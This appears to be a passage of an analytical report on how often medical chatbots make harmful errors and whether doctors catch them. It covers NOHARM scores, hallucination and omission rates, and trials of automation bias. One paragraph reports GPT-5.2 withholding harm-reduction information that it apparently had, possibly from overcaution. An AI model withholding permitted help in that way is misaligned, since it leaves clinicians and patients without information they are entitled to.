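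The main score combines precision, the share of a chatbot's recommendations that the experts rated appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Both are weighted by severity, with 1 point for a mild item, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one. Suppose a case has one severe, one moderate and three mild items to recommend, for a total of 35 points. A chatbot that leaves out all three mild items still has a recall of 32/35, or 91%. If it leaves out only the severe one, its recall is 11/35, or 31%. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

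$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Two Google models mark the answers. They agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other, but they often count an action as missing when the answer only implies it.

### The results of July 2026

The July version covers 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health that retrieve information from medical sources. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that the clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the general-purpose models in 8.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

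These percentages don't measure how often patients are harmed. The doctor might notice the missing test, or the patient might not need it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as rates of real clinical events.

Doing nothing would cause severe harm in about 37% of the cases, so the patients in those cases must have urgently needed some action. The worst model may therefore have failed in up to two-thirds of those cases, and the best tool in up to one in thirteen.

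The July figures aren't comparable with those from December 2025. In the December version, the 31 models made severe errors in about 9% to 22% of cases, and doing nothing was a severe error in 29%, a lower rate than in July. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous in seven months, so the revised scoring must have changed the results.

The first version compared the models with ten specialists in internal medicine, who answered 30 of the cases as generalists. They could use the internet and medical reference works but not AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on avoiding harm, while the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. On average, the models recommended every important action in a larger share of cases than the physicians did, by 15.6 percentage points. In the July version, a trial of 101 physicians found that GPT-5.4 improved their plans.

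The models did well, but the comparison disadvantages the physicians because another generalist had found the cases difficult enough to refer, and specialists wrote the answer key. The result suggests that a family doctor with a difficult skin case might benefit from consulting a good model while waiting for the dermatologist, but not that the model is as good as the dermatologist.

### Which tool is best

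Several companies have used NOHARM in their advertising. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) gives its tool LiSA first place, with an overall score of 86.15% and the 2.9% rate of severe errors. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, named Doximity's tool the winner. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that a rigorous study wouldn't let companies ask for re-tests. One company did ask for a manual test to be repeated because it was updating its system at the time, and Wu and colleagues published both results.

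The order hardly matters, because the differences between the four clinical tools weren't statistically significant. The test is also smaller than its 1,100 tasks suggest. A model that fails on one case tends to fail on its variants too, and Wu and colleagues put the correlation between results on the same case, *ρ*, at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 tasks per case, the number of unrelated tasks that would give the same information is

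$$\frac{1100}{1 + 10\rho}$$

or between about 116 and 183. A test of that size can separate a rate of 3% from one of 20%, but not from one of 5%.

The highest score so far comes from Medscape, a medical information company, which reported 88.6% for its Clarus model in November 2026, compared with 86.2% for the best published rival, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*. By then, 30% of the test cases had been public for five months. Wu and colleagues showed that someone could tune a system to score almost perfectly on the public cases, but that its much lower score on the private ones would reveal the tuning. They found no such pattern in the systems they tested, but companies' self-reported scores need the same check.

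Nobody appears to have published NOHARM scores for the newest general-purpose models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests several recent ones on a narrower question, which patients need urgent attention. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, too close to the next four models to call it the best. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.1 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored −116.6, worse than sending every patient for urgent care. Cortico sells medical software, but it disclosed that the test's earlier answer key had disagreed with the reference in 37 of 142 cases. Earlier versions may therefore have blamed models for some errors that were in the key.

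Results from other studies conflict on whether doctors should prefer clinical AI tools to general chatbots. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health reported that OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI did worse than models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on three sets of questions. Less than a month later, a team led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on more than 600 questions.

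Palmer describes weaknesses in both studies. Two of the three NYU sets were public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training, and the third consisted of 100 questions from NYU's own doctors. OpenEvidence had proposed the second study and supplied the questions. The NYU doctors' questions were also much shorter than those in Feng's study. General models may be better at short factual questions and clinical tools at long cases, so both studies could be right. NOHARM's cases are long and mostly private, so it is better evidence about management plans than about quick questions.

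### Mostly omissions

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the July version and 76.6% in the first version. The typical dangerous answer contains sound advice but leaves out a test, referral or warning that the patient needed.

The design of the test accounts for part of that share. In the first version, Wu and colleagues calculated that a program choosing options at random would also have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission, because the cases contain many essential actions. Strict marking also raises the count, since some of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may not regard as part of the question, although the instructions asked for them. Even so, the models omitted essential actions more often than expected by chance, and the better models in the first version did better mostly because they left out fewer tests and follow-up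 steps.

A model that scores well on a knowledge test may still give incomplete answers. None of the general or medical benchmarks that the team compared with the first version predicted how complete a model's plans were. Two predicted safety, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.64, but each left about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. High scores may not carry over to complete plans because a model can correctly answer an exam question about a blood test without suggesting the test for a patient who needs it.

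Models may also leave out information they could have given. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous when someone won't stop it), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while Claude Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral all averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 did well on most scenarios in another category, so it probably didn't lack medical knowledge. Perhaps its training had made it too cautious about the subject. If so, a doctor in addiction medicine might get worse answers than a colleague who uses the same model for chest pain.

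Prompts can reduce omissions. On NOHARM, general-purpose models did best with an instruction to be complete, but several clinical tools did better without one, probably because their developers had already built in something similar. Review by a different model improved the advice by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, which suggests that models make partly different errors. But the gain depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

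### Summarising a consultation

When a chatbot summarises a consultation, the transcript contains everything the note needs, so the chatbot doesn't have to work out what is missing from the doctor's question. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare generated notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences, and found that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

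The doctors graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. They graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for about three-quarters of the major errors, so most of the danger came from missing information, as in NOHARM.

These rates look far lower than NOHARM's partly because they are per sentence rather than per patient. At 1.47%, ten notes of 30 sentences each, which a busy clinic could produce in a morning, would contain about four hallucinated sentences in total.

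The results are also old and may be too favourable. The journal received the paper in August 2024, so the models date from then or earlier. Most of the researchers worked at Tortus AI, which develops such software, and they had refined their prompts over a series of experiments. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47%, the rate in this study, to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, of which only two tested a system on data from another institution and only one analysed the risk to patients. A hospital that wants to know how well a tool summarises its own consultations would have to test it there.

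### False details in the question

The error sometimes comes from the doctor, who may mistype the name of a test or repeat a patient's mistaken account of an earlier diagnosis. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York put one invented detail, such as a blood test that doesn't exist, into each of 300 case descriptions and gave them to six models. On average, the models repeated the invention or elaborated on it in 66% of their answers. A prompt telling them to use only validated clinical information cut this to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

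A warning helped considerably, but GPT-4o still treated almost a quarter of the fabrications as real. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so neither figure describes what a doctor would find today.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes this one as unlike real use because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. That objection is fair, and it means the 66% doesn't measure how often answers are wrong in ordinary use. If one question in 200 contained a false detail and a model accepted 44% of them, only about 0.2% of its answers would be wrong for this reason. The experiment matters more because it shows that a doctor who is unsure whether a test exists can't find out by mentioning it to a chatbot and seeing whether the reply sounds informed.

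Mount Sinai has since led a larger study of prompts, which tested how 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions rather than to a false detail. A brief safety reminder reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). A reminder is easy to add, so it is worth including. But it prevented only about two in five of the potentially harmful choices, too few to justify a doctor checking the answers less carefully.

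### Why a hallucination rate can mislead

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions named something fictitious, so any substantive detail a model gave about it was unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan also checked the models' citations against two publication databases. They then sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic ones, because an ordinary hallucination rate counts a fabricated citation the same as a fabricated treatment protocol.

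An orthodontist who looks up a fabricated citation will fail to find it and may lose ten minutes. If she follows a fabricated protocol, she may damage a patient's teeth. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 20 of 100 answers, and we borrow NOHARM's weights, with 1 point for a fabricated citation and 24 for a fabricated protocol:

| Model | Fabricated citations | Fabricated protocols | Hallucination rate | Weighted harm |
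|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 20% | 66 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 20% | 434 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10% | 125 |

In an example with invented numbers, models A and B have the same hallucination rate, but B's errors are more than six times as harmful. Model C hallucinates half as often as A but is still more dangerous, so an orthodontist who chose the model with the lowest hallucination rate would choose wrongly.

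The weights are debatable, because a fabricated citation is more serious if it persuades a doctor to accept a bad protocol, and a bad protocol is less serious if it is so absurd that nobody would follow it. But counting all hallucinations equally is also a choice of weights, and it is harder to defend.

Even for citations alone, the rate depends on what counts as an error. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 gave on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. It reports a hallucination rate of 55.0%, which counts both the 85 references (28.3%) to publications that don't exist and the 80 that cite real publications but get some detail wrong. A doctor can often still find a paper if only the page number is wrong. By contrast, the check of OpenEvidence's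 references described earlier confirmed none as fabricated.

### Error rates by task

The accuracy of a chatbot's diagnosis depends heavily on how much information it has been given. Hoodline's *Boston Docs Put AI Chatbots To The Test* (2026) describes a study in which 21 models worked through 29 cases in stages. The models often reached the right final diagnosis once they had all the details, but did badly at the earlier steps. Doctors usually want help at those earlier steps, when they are deciding which diseases to consider and which tests to order.

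The measures are too different for a single ranking of tasks, but together they show roughly where the problems are:

| Task | Models | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a consultation (Asgari and colleagues) | From 2024 or earlier | Sentences | 1.47% hallucinated, 3.45% omitted |
| Looking up a source (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*) | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | References | 28.3% didn't exist, 55.0% had some error |
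| Diagnosis (Hoodline) | 21 models, reported in May 2026 | Steps in 29 cases | Often right at the end, poor earlier |
| Management plan (Wu and colleagues) | 20 general models, July 2026 | Cases with a potentially severe error | 8.9% to 24.6% |
| Management plan (Wu and colleagues) | 4 clinical tools, July 2026 | Cases with a potentially severe error | 2.9% to 5.4% |

In medicine, as in law, chatbots seem to be most reliable when the user supplies the text, and less reliable when they have to decide what matters for a patient. The table doesn't cover looking up simple facts, such as the usual dose of a drug, which doctors must do constantly. The citation study is a poor substitute, because a model can give the right dose without being able to name the paper it came from.

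### What a study in practice would need

All of these tests give the chatbot a prepared question. In practice the doctor writes the question and may leave out the symptom that matters. Researchers could ask a random sample of doctors for permission to link their questions to their patients' records. Specialists would read each record and write down what the patient needed before comparing this with the chatbot's answer. The researchers could then distinguish the model's errors from those caused by an incomplete question. If they also recorded what the doctor did, they would know how many errors reached the patient.

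This would give an error rate, but not the effect on patients' health, which also depends on what doctors would have done without the chatbot. A randomised trial could measure that, but it would have to be large. Suppose 10% of patients return to hospital within a month, and good advice would cut this to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 13,500 patients:

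$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.09 \times 0.91)}{(0.10 - 0.09)^2} \approx 13{,}500$$

The trial would need more patients if the researchers randomised whole clinics, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. Jonathan Chen, one of the senior researchers behind NOHARM, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than such trials can finish.

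Nadler would rather compare health systems that happen to have adopted different tools, and look at readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths. That would be faster, but Ethan Goh, who also worked on NOHARM, points out that the systems would differ in many other ways. A hospital that buys the best chatbot may also have more nurses. A hospital group could address this problem by introducing a tool at its clinics one after another, in random order. Researchers could then compare each clinic's results before and after, and use the clinics still waiting to measure what was changing anyway. The group could let the developer update the model during the study, as long as it recorded the dates and tested each version on the same private cases.

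## Whether professionals and students notice the errors

A chatbot's mistake harms a patient or client only if someone acts on it. Courts and medical boards expect the lawyer or doctor to catch it first, and several research teams have tested whether doctors do. The researchers planted the errors or had experts mark the answers beforehand, so they knew which answers were wrong. The participants were doctors, trainees and medical students, so the results apply to lawyers only by analogy.

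### Planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

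In the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. *NEJM AI* published the trial in April 2026. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, gives the published result as 90% against 76%, which matches the preprint's figures for the first choice of diagnosis, not the main score.

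These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the physicians did equally well on those in both groups, the whole gap arose in the other three, where their first choice was right only about 62% of the time:

$$90.5 - 2 \times (90.5 - 76.1) \approx 62$$

Some physicians in the group with flawed advice never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If those who didn't consult it were right as often as the group with unaltered advice, those who did were right in only about half of the flawed cases. This rough estimate suggests that about four times in ten, a wrong recommendation misled the physician who read it.

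Everyone in the trial had taken the training course and could use the reference sources, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that these made no difference. Physicians without them might have done even worse.

The 14-point gap also doesn't measure the damage chatbots do in ordinary practice, because half of the recommendations in the study contained planted errors. If one recommendation in 20 contained such an error and physicians caught the same share of them, their average score would fall by about 1.4 points. But they might catch a smaller share, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

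### Whether the AI label matters

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who want reliance to match measured performance, object that wrong information ordinarily has this effect. A doctor who gets a wrong potassium result from the laboratory may choose the wrong treatment even if she trusts the laboratory no more than she should.

Both groups in the trial received ChatGPT's advice, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, so the trial can't settle whether the physicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from AI. Testing that would take a third group that read the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believed an experienced colleague had written them. If that group did better, the AI label added weight to the advice, but if it did just as badly, the physicians' attitude to machines wouldn't explain the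 result. A fourth group with no advice would show how many of the cases the physicians could solve alone, and therefore whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

Patients suffer the same harm whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to any confident advice, but the remedy may differ. If doctors defer to AI in particular, a warning about AI could help. If they defer to any confident advice, they also need to check their colleagues' notes more carefully, and a warning about AI alone might just lead them to reject more of its right answers.

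*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. In this experiment, 372 Danish general practitioners (GPs) read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection and estimated how likely it was. They could then change their estimates after seeing a test result. Some saw a urine dipstick result, while others saw the same result presented as an equally accurate AI tool's prediction. The GPs changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

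These doctors gave AI too little weight, so the word "AI" alone doesn't seem to make doctors credulous. But the tool was hypothetical and only predicted whether the patient had an infection. A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose, and those reasons may persuade doctors. GPs also use dipsticks all the time, so they may have preferred the familiar test without being especially suspicious of AI.

The GPs also misjudged how much a negative AI result should change their minds. Huang and colleagues cite figures for the relevant part of the dipstick test: it is positive in 81% of patients who have an infection and negative in 58% of those who don't. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise that chance to 66% and a negative result should lower it to 25%:

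$$\frac{0.81}{0.81 + 0.42} \approx 0.66 \qquad \frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.58} \approx 0.25$$

A negative result should change the estimate more than a positive one. GPs allowed for this with the dipstick but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

In another part of the experiment, the AI's prediction already took the dipstick result into account. The researchers told the GPs this, but the GPs still treated the result as almost entirely new evidence. A doctor could make the same mistake with a chatbot by treating the article its answer was based on as independent confirmation. If the article is wrong, the two will agree and she will become more confident in the error.

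The follow-up to Qazi's trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that physicians can catch more errors when they know which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on the judgments of three other models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

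This doesn't prove that the others had been careless, because the traffic lights both drew attention to doubtful recommendations and provided a second opinion from three models. To separate the two effects, the researchers could give one group traffic lights that serve as a general reminder to check carefully, without indicating which recommendations are doubtful.

### Learning from patients' results

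A doctor who misses an AI's error might notice it later, when patients don't respond as the AI predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

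In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labelled highly sensitive or less sensitive. The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. By withholding the drug, each doctor missed about seven recoveries among the 30 patients labelled less sensitive and fewer than two among the other 30. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the highly sensitive and 51 for the less sensitive.

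In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0. The doctors rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. They had treated only 37% of the less sensitive group, so they had seen many untreated patients recover.

The doctors' choices made the false labels harder to detect. In the first experiment, a typical doctor left only about three of the highly sensitive patients untreated, so she saw little of how they did without the drug. She could still have compared recovery rates among the patients she treated in each group, about 27 and 17 people, but those rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. A single doctor who had reason to trust the labels therefore had too little evidence to reject them with confidence. This partly excuses the doctors in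 the first experiment, but it is a weaker excuse for those in the second, many of whom failed to notice that untreated patients did just as well as treated ones.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to a classification system may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. The results also do not show that doctors are especially prone to follow AI. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public did not emphasise AI and produced the same pattern, and neither of the new experiments included a group that saw the same labels from a human source. In the first experiment, the doctors' opinions of AI and of the system's reliability had no detectable effect on how often they treated patients. A hospital that asks its doctors how much they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

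### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, the dermatology system that retrieves and cites sources, with 46 physicians who did not know that some of its answers were wrong. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited and marked whether each passage supported the answer. They could then keep or change their own answer. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with CORA's help, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

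Their rates of adopting right advice (RAIR) and resisting wrong advice (RSR) were almost identical, at just over 64%, but these figures conceal two very different patterns, which appear when Chanda and colleagues divide the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
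|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians were about four times as likely to accept CORA's right advice as its wrong advice when no citation seemed to support the advice, but only 1.2 times as likely when one did. When their own answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

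Physicians still had good reason to take the citations seriously. When either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support and in 50 of 75 without it. A physician who accepted every apparently supported answer would therefore have corrected about five errors for each one introduced. But this rule gives no protection when an apparently supported answer is wrong, because a wrong answer with a convincing citation looks just like a right one.

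The physicians rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA. In 33 of those cases they saw no supporting citation, which may be why. They also changed 23 right answers of their own to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of these, but the counts imply that it had given the same right answer as the physician in the other six. Perhaps a cited passage confused the physicians in those six cases, or they reconsidered.

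The table shows an association, and the apparent support may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. The researchers didn't randomly assign convincing citations to answers. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have read the passages more generously. Some questions may also have been harder, with ambiguous passages and physicians who were less sure of their own answers.

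Researchers could test the cause by showing participants the same wrong answer with one of four randomly assigned accompaniments: a passage that seems to support it, one that only covers the same disease, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would also vary whether the answer is right.

The sample is also small, with only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 8 of 23 against 23 of 25, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The first proportion, 35%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%, and it would have been 48% if three more physicians had kept their answers.

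Physicians in practice could do better or worse than this. The researchers hid the names of the sources, highlighted the relevant sentences and told participants not to consult anything else. A physician in a clinic could recognise a weak source or open a guideline and read beyond the cited passage. But nobody would require her to judge each citation before deciding, and she might not read any of them.

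She might also see the chatbot's answer before forming her own. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially when it came with an explanation. Because the physicians in the CORA study had to answer first, the study may underestimate how often doctors accept wrong answers in practice.

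### Adding what the chatbot left out

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM, the test of medical advice, were omissions, so doctors also need to notice when something is missing. The trial that Wu and colleagues published with NOHARM gives some evidence on whether they do. In April 2026, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the test's cases. They did two cases with the internet and reference works but no AI, two with access to a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and two with any resources they liked. The researchers varied the order of these conditions so that practice wouldn't favour one of them.

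The physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they had access to AI, but many AI systems working alone scored higher than they did. Physicians who actually used AI had a larger advantage, although they may have differed from the others in skill or had easier cases.

The researchers then compared the chats with the plans, using records covering 222 cases and 72 of the physicians. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate test, treatment or follow-up that the physician left out of the plan. The physicians also included some appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the original plans or the suggestions alone.

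That combined plan was calculated rather than produced by a physician. Accepting every suggestion would also do harm whenever the model made a dangerous one. The comparison counts appropriate actions, so it shows that physicians could supply some of what was missing, but it does not measure how often they rejected bad advice.

The physicians may have had reasons for leaving suggestions out, such as doubting that some tests were worth ordering. NOHARM's strict marking may also have counted some actions as missing when the plans implied them. Even so, the result fits the CORA study and the Danish experiment, where physicians also underused correct answers.

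Physicians sent the chatbot an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more scored no higher. They may have sent more messages about the cases they found hardest, which would hide any benefit. Follow-up questions might also help only if physicians ask for something specific, such as which dangerous diagnosis the plan doesn't rule out.

### Students and junior doctors

Beginners have less knowledge to check an answer against, and those in the experiments missed most errors. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, junior clinicians were asked to find hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated consultations. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, according to Ashoo, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding errors that could do more harm, so they don't seem to have let trivial errors pass in order to concentrate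 on dangerous ones.

A detection rate can mislead on its own, because someone who calls every statement false will find every error. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) avoids this problem by asking general practice trainees to judge a set of ChatGPT-4o responses that was half right and half wrong. They could mark each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The study recruited 142 trainees at four Chinese hospitals and included 137 in its analysis. ChatGPT-4o had answered 386 questions from a Chinese medical examination, and experts found 87 of its responses faulty, including 13 with the right answer but a flawed explanation.

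The typical trainee accepted 86% of the right responses but rejected only 26% of the wrong ones. Overall, trainees judged 55% of the responses correctly, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every response.

The study also reports *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people can tell two things apart. If *H* is the share of right responses that a trainee accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

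$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The typical shares give 1.08 − 0.64, or about 0.44, close to the reported average of 0.39. Someone who couldn't tell right from wrong at all would score 0, and someone who accepted 86% of right responses and only 14% of wrong ones would score about 2.2.

Trainees were worst at judging responses about clinical practice, where ChatGPT-4o was also wrong most often. Experts found only 44.2% of those responses correct, compared with 80.1% overall. The trainees applied a stricter standard to these responses, so they seem to have sensed the difficulty, but they still struggled to tell which ones were wrong.

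Frequent users of AI also tended to be stricter, but this finding depends on about a dozen people, the 8% of trainees who used it frequently for academic research. The researchers excluded five questionnaires with "all correct answers". This made the group look slightly worse if those trainees had judged every response correctly, or slightly better if they had ticked "correct" every time.

The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they couldn't look anything up. The experiment therefore measured whether they could recognise an error from memory, which is only the first part of verification. A trainee who marks a response as uncertain and then consults a guideline may still catch the error, but one who is sure a wrong response is right probably won't check.

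*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 111 junior medical students made diagnoses with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate. Correct explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations were not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

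Unlike Qazi's trial, this one included a comparison without AI explanations, so it shows that bad advice was worse than no advice. The evidence that good advice was useless is weaker, because a trial with 111 students could miss a modest benefit. The result also concerns explanations, and a student might gain more from a correct diagnosis that she can look up than from an argument she can't yet judge.

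### How much experience helps

These studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much better experienced doctors are at catching errors. Two medical imaging studies used software that wasn't a chatbot, but their results are useful because people with different levels of experience did the same task and saw the same wrong suggestions.

In one of them, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

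| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the software's suggestions were right. They differed when the suggestions were wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the mammograms right. A hospital that looked only at cases where the software was right might wrongly conclude that beginners could use it as safely as senior radiologists.

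The second study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, so their advantage may have come partly from ignoring its advice. Ignoring the AI would protect them from its errors but also stop them from learning from its right answers.

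If chatbots have a similar effect, experienced doctors will catch more errors within their own field than juniors will. But clinicians often ask OpenEvidence questions outside their own specialty, and a cardiologist who asks about a rash may be closer to a trainee than to a dermatologist at spotting errors. An experiment could test this by giving the same doctors flawed answers from their own field and from another.

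### The errors that nobody has measured properly

In the experiments, physicians caught some wrong diagnoses and treatments but missed many. When a source is misreported, the CORA study suggests that doctors are good at resisting the wrong answer if they can see that the citation doesn't support it, but poor at resisting it if the citation seems to. In the trial of 101 physicians, doctors added some of the omitted actions. None of these studies tested whether doctors would look up a citation and find that the source didn't exist, although that is probably the easiest error to catch.

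These studies also did not test doctors on their own patients. A doctor in a clinic can ask the patient another question or notice that he looks too ill for the chatbot's diagnosis, but she also has other patients waiting. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on clinicians who work with language models preliminary and highly uncertain. They found that documentation quality improved but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%, and they call for trials in everyday care at several hospitals.

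None of the experiments included lawyers or judges. Court cases offer some evidence. In one, an American lawyer worked on an AI draft for six hours and still filed three false quotations. But court records contain only the errors that lawyers missed, so they can't provide a detection rate. The harmful answers that contract professors flagged don't provide one either, because nobody had established beforehand which answers were wrong.

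Lawyers may do better than the doctors in these experiments because they have databases for checking citations, an opponent who will look for mistakes, and perhaps more time. But the CORA result should worry them, since legal research consists largely of deciding whether a source supports a claim. A real judgment on the right subject, with a sentence that seems to support the claim, could persuade a lawyer just as an apparently supportive passage persuaded the dermatologists.

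A comparable experiment could give lawyers a memorandum with an invented case, a misreported judgment, a misapplied rule and a missing precedent, along with their usual databases and a realistic deadline. The researchers would tell half the lawyers that a chatbot wrote it and the other half that a trainee did. They could then see which errors lawyers catch and whether lawyers check a chatbot's work differently from a trainee's. A second memorandum without errors would show how often lawyers object to correct statements. The researchers would also need to record how long the lawyers spent, because a lawyer with unlimited time could repeat the research and find almost every error.

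## Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj predicts that thorough checking will use up most of the time chatbots save in core legal work. Several research teams have timed law students and doctors working with and without AI, and the time saved depended heavily on the task. Most of these studies measured time more carefully than the errors left in the finished work.

### Trials with law students

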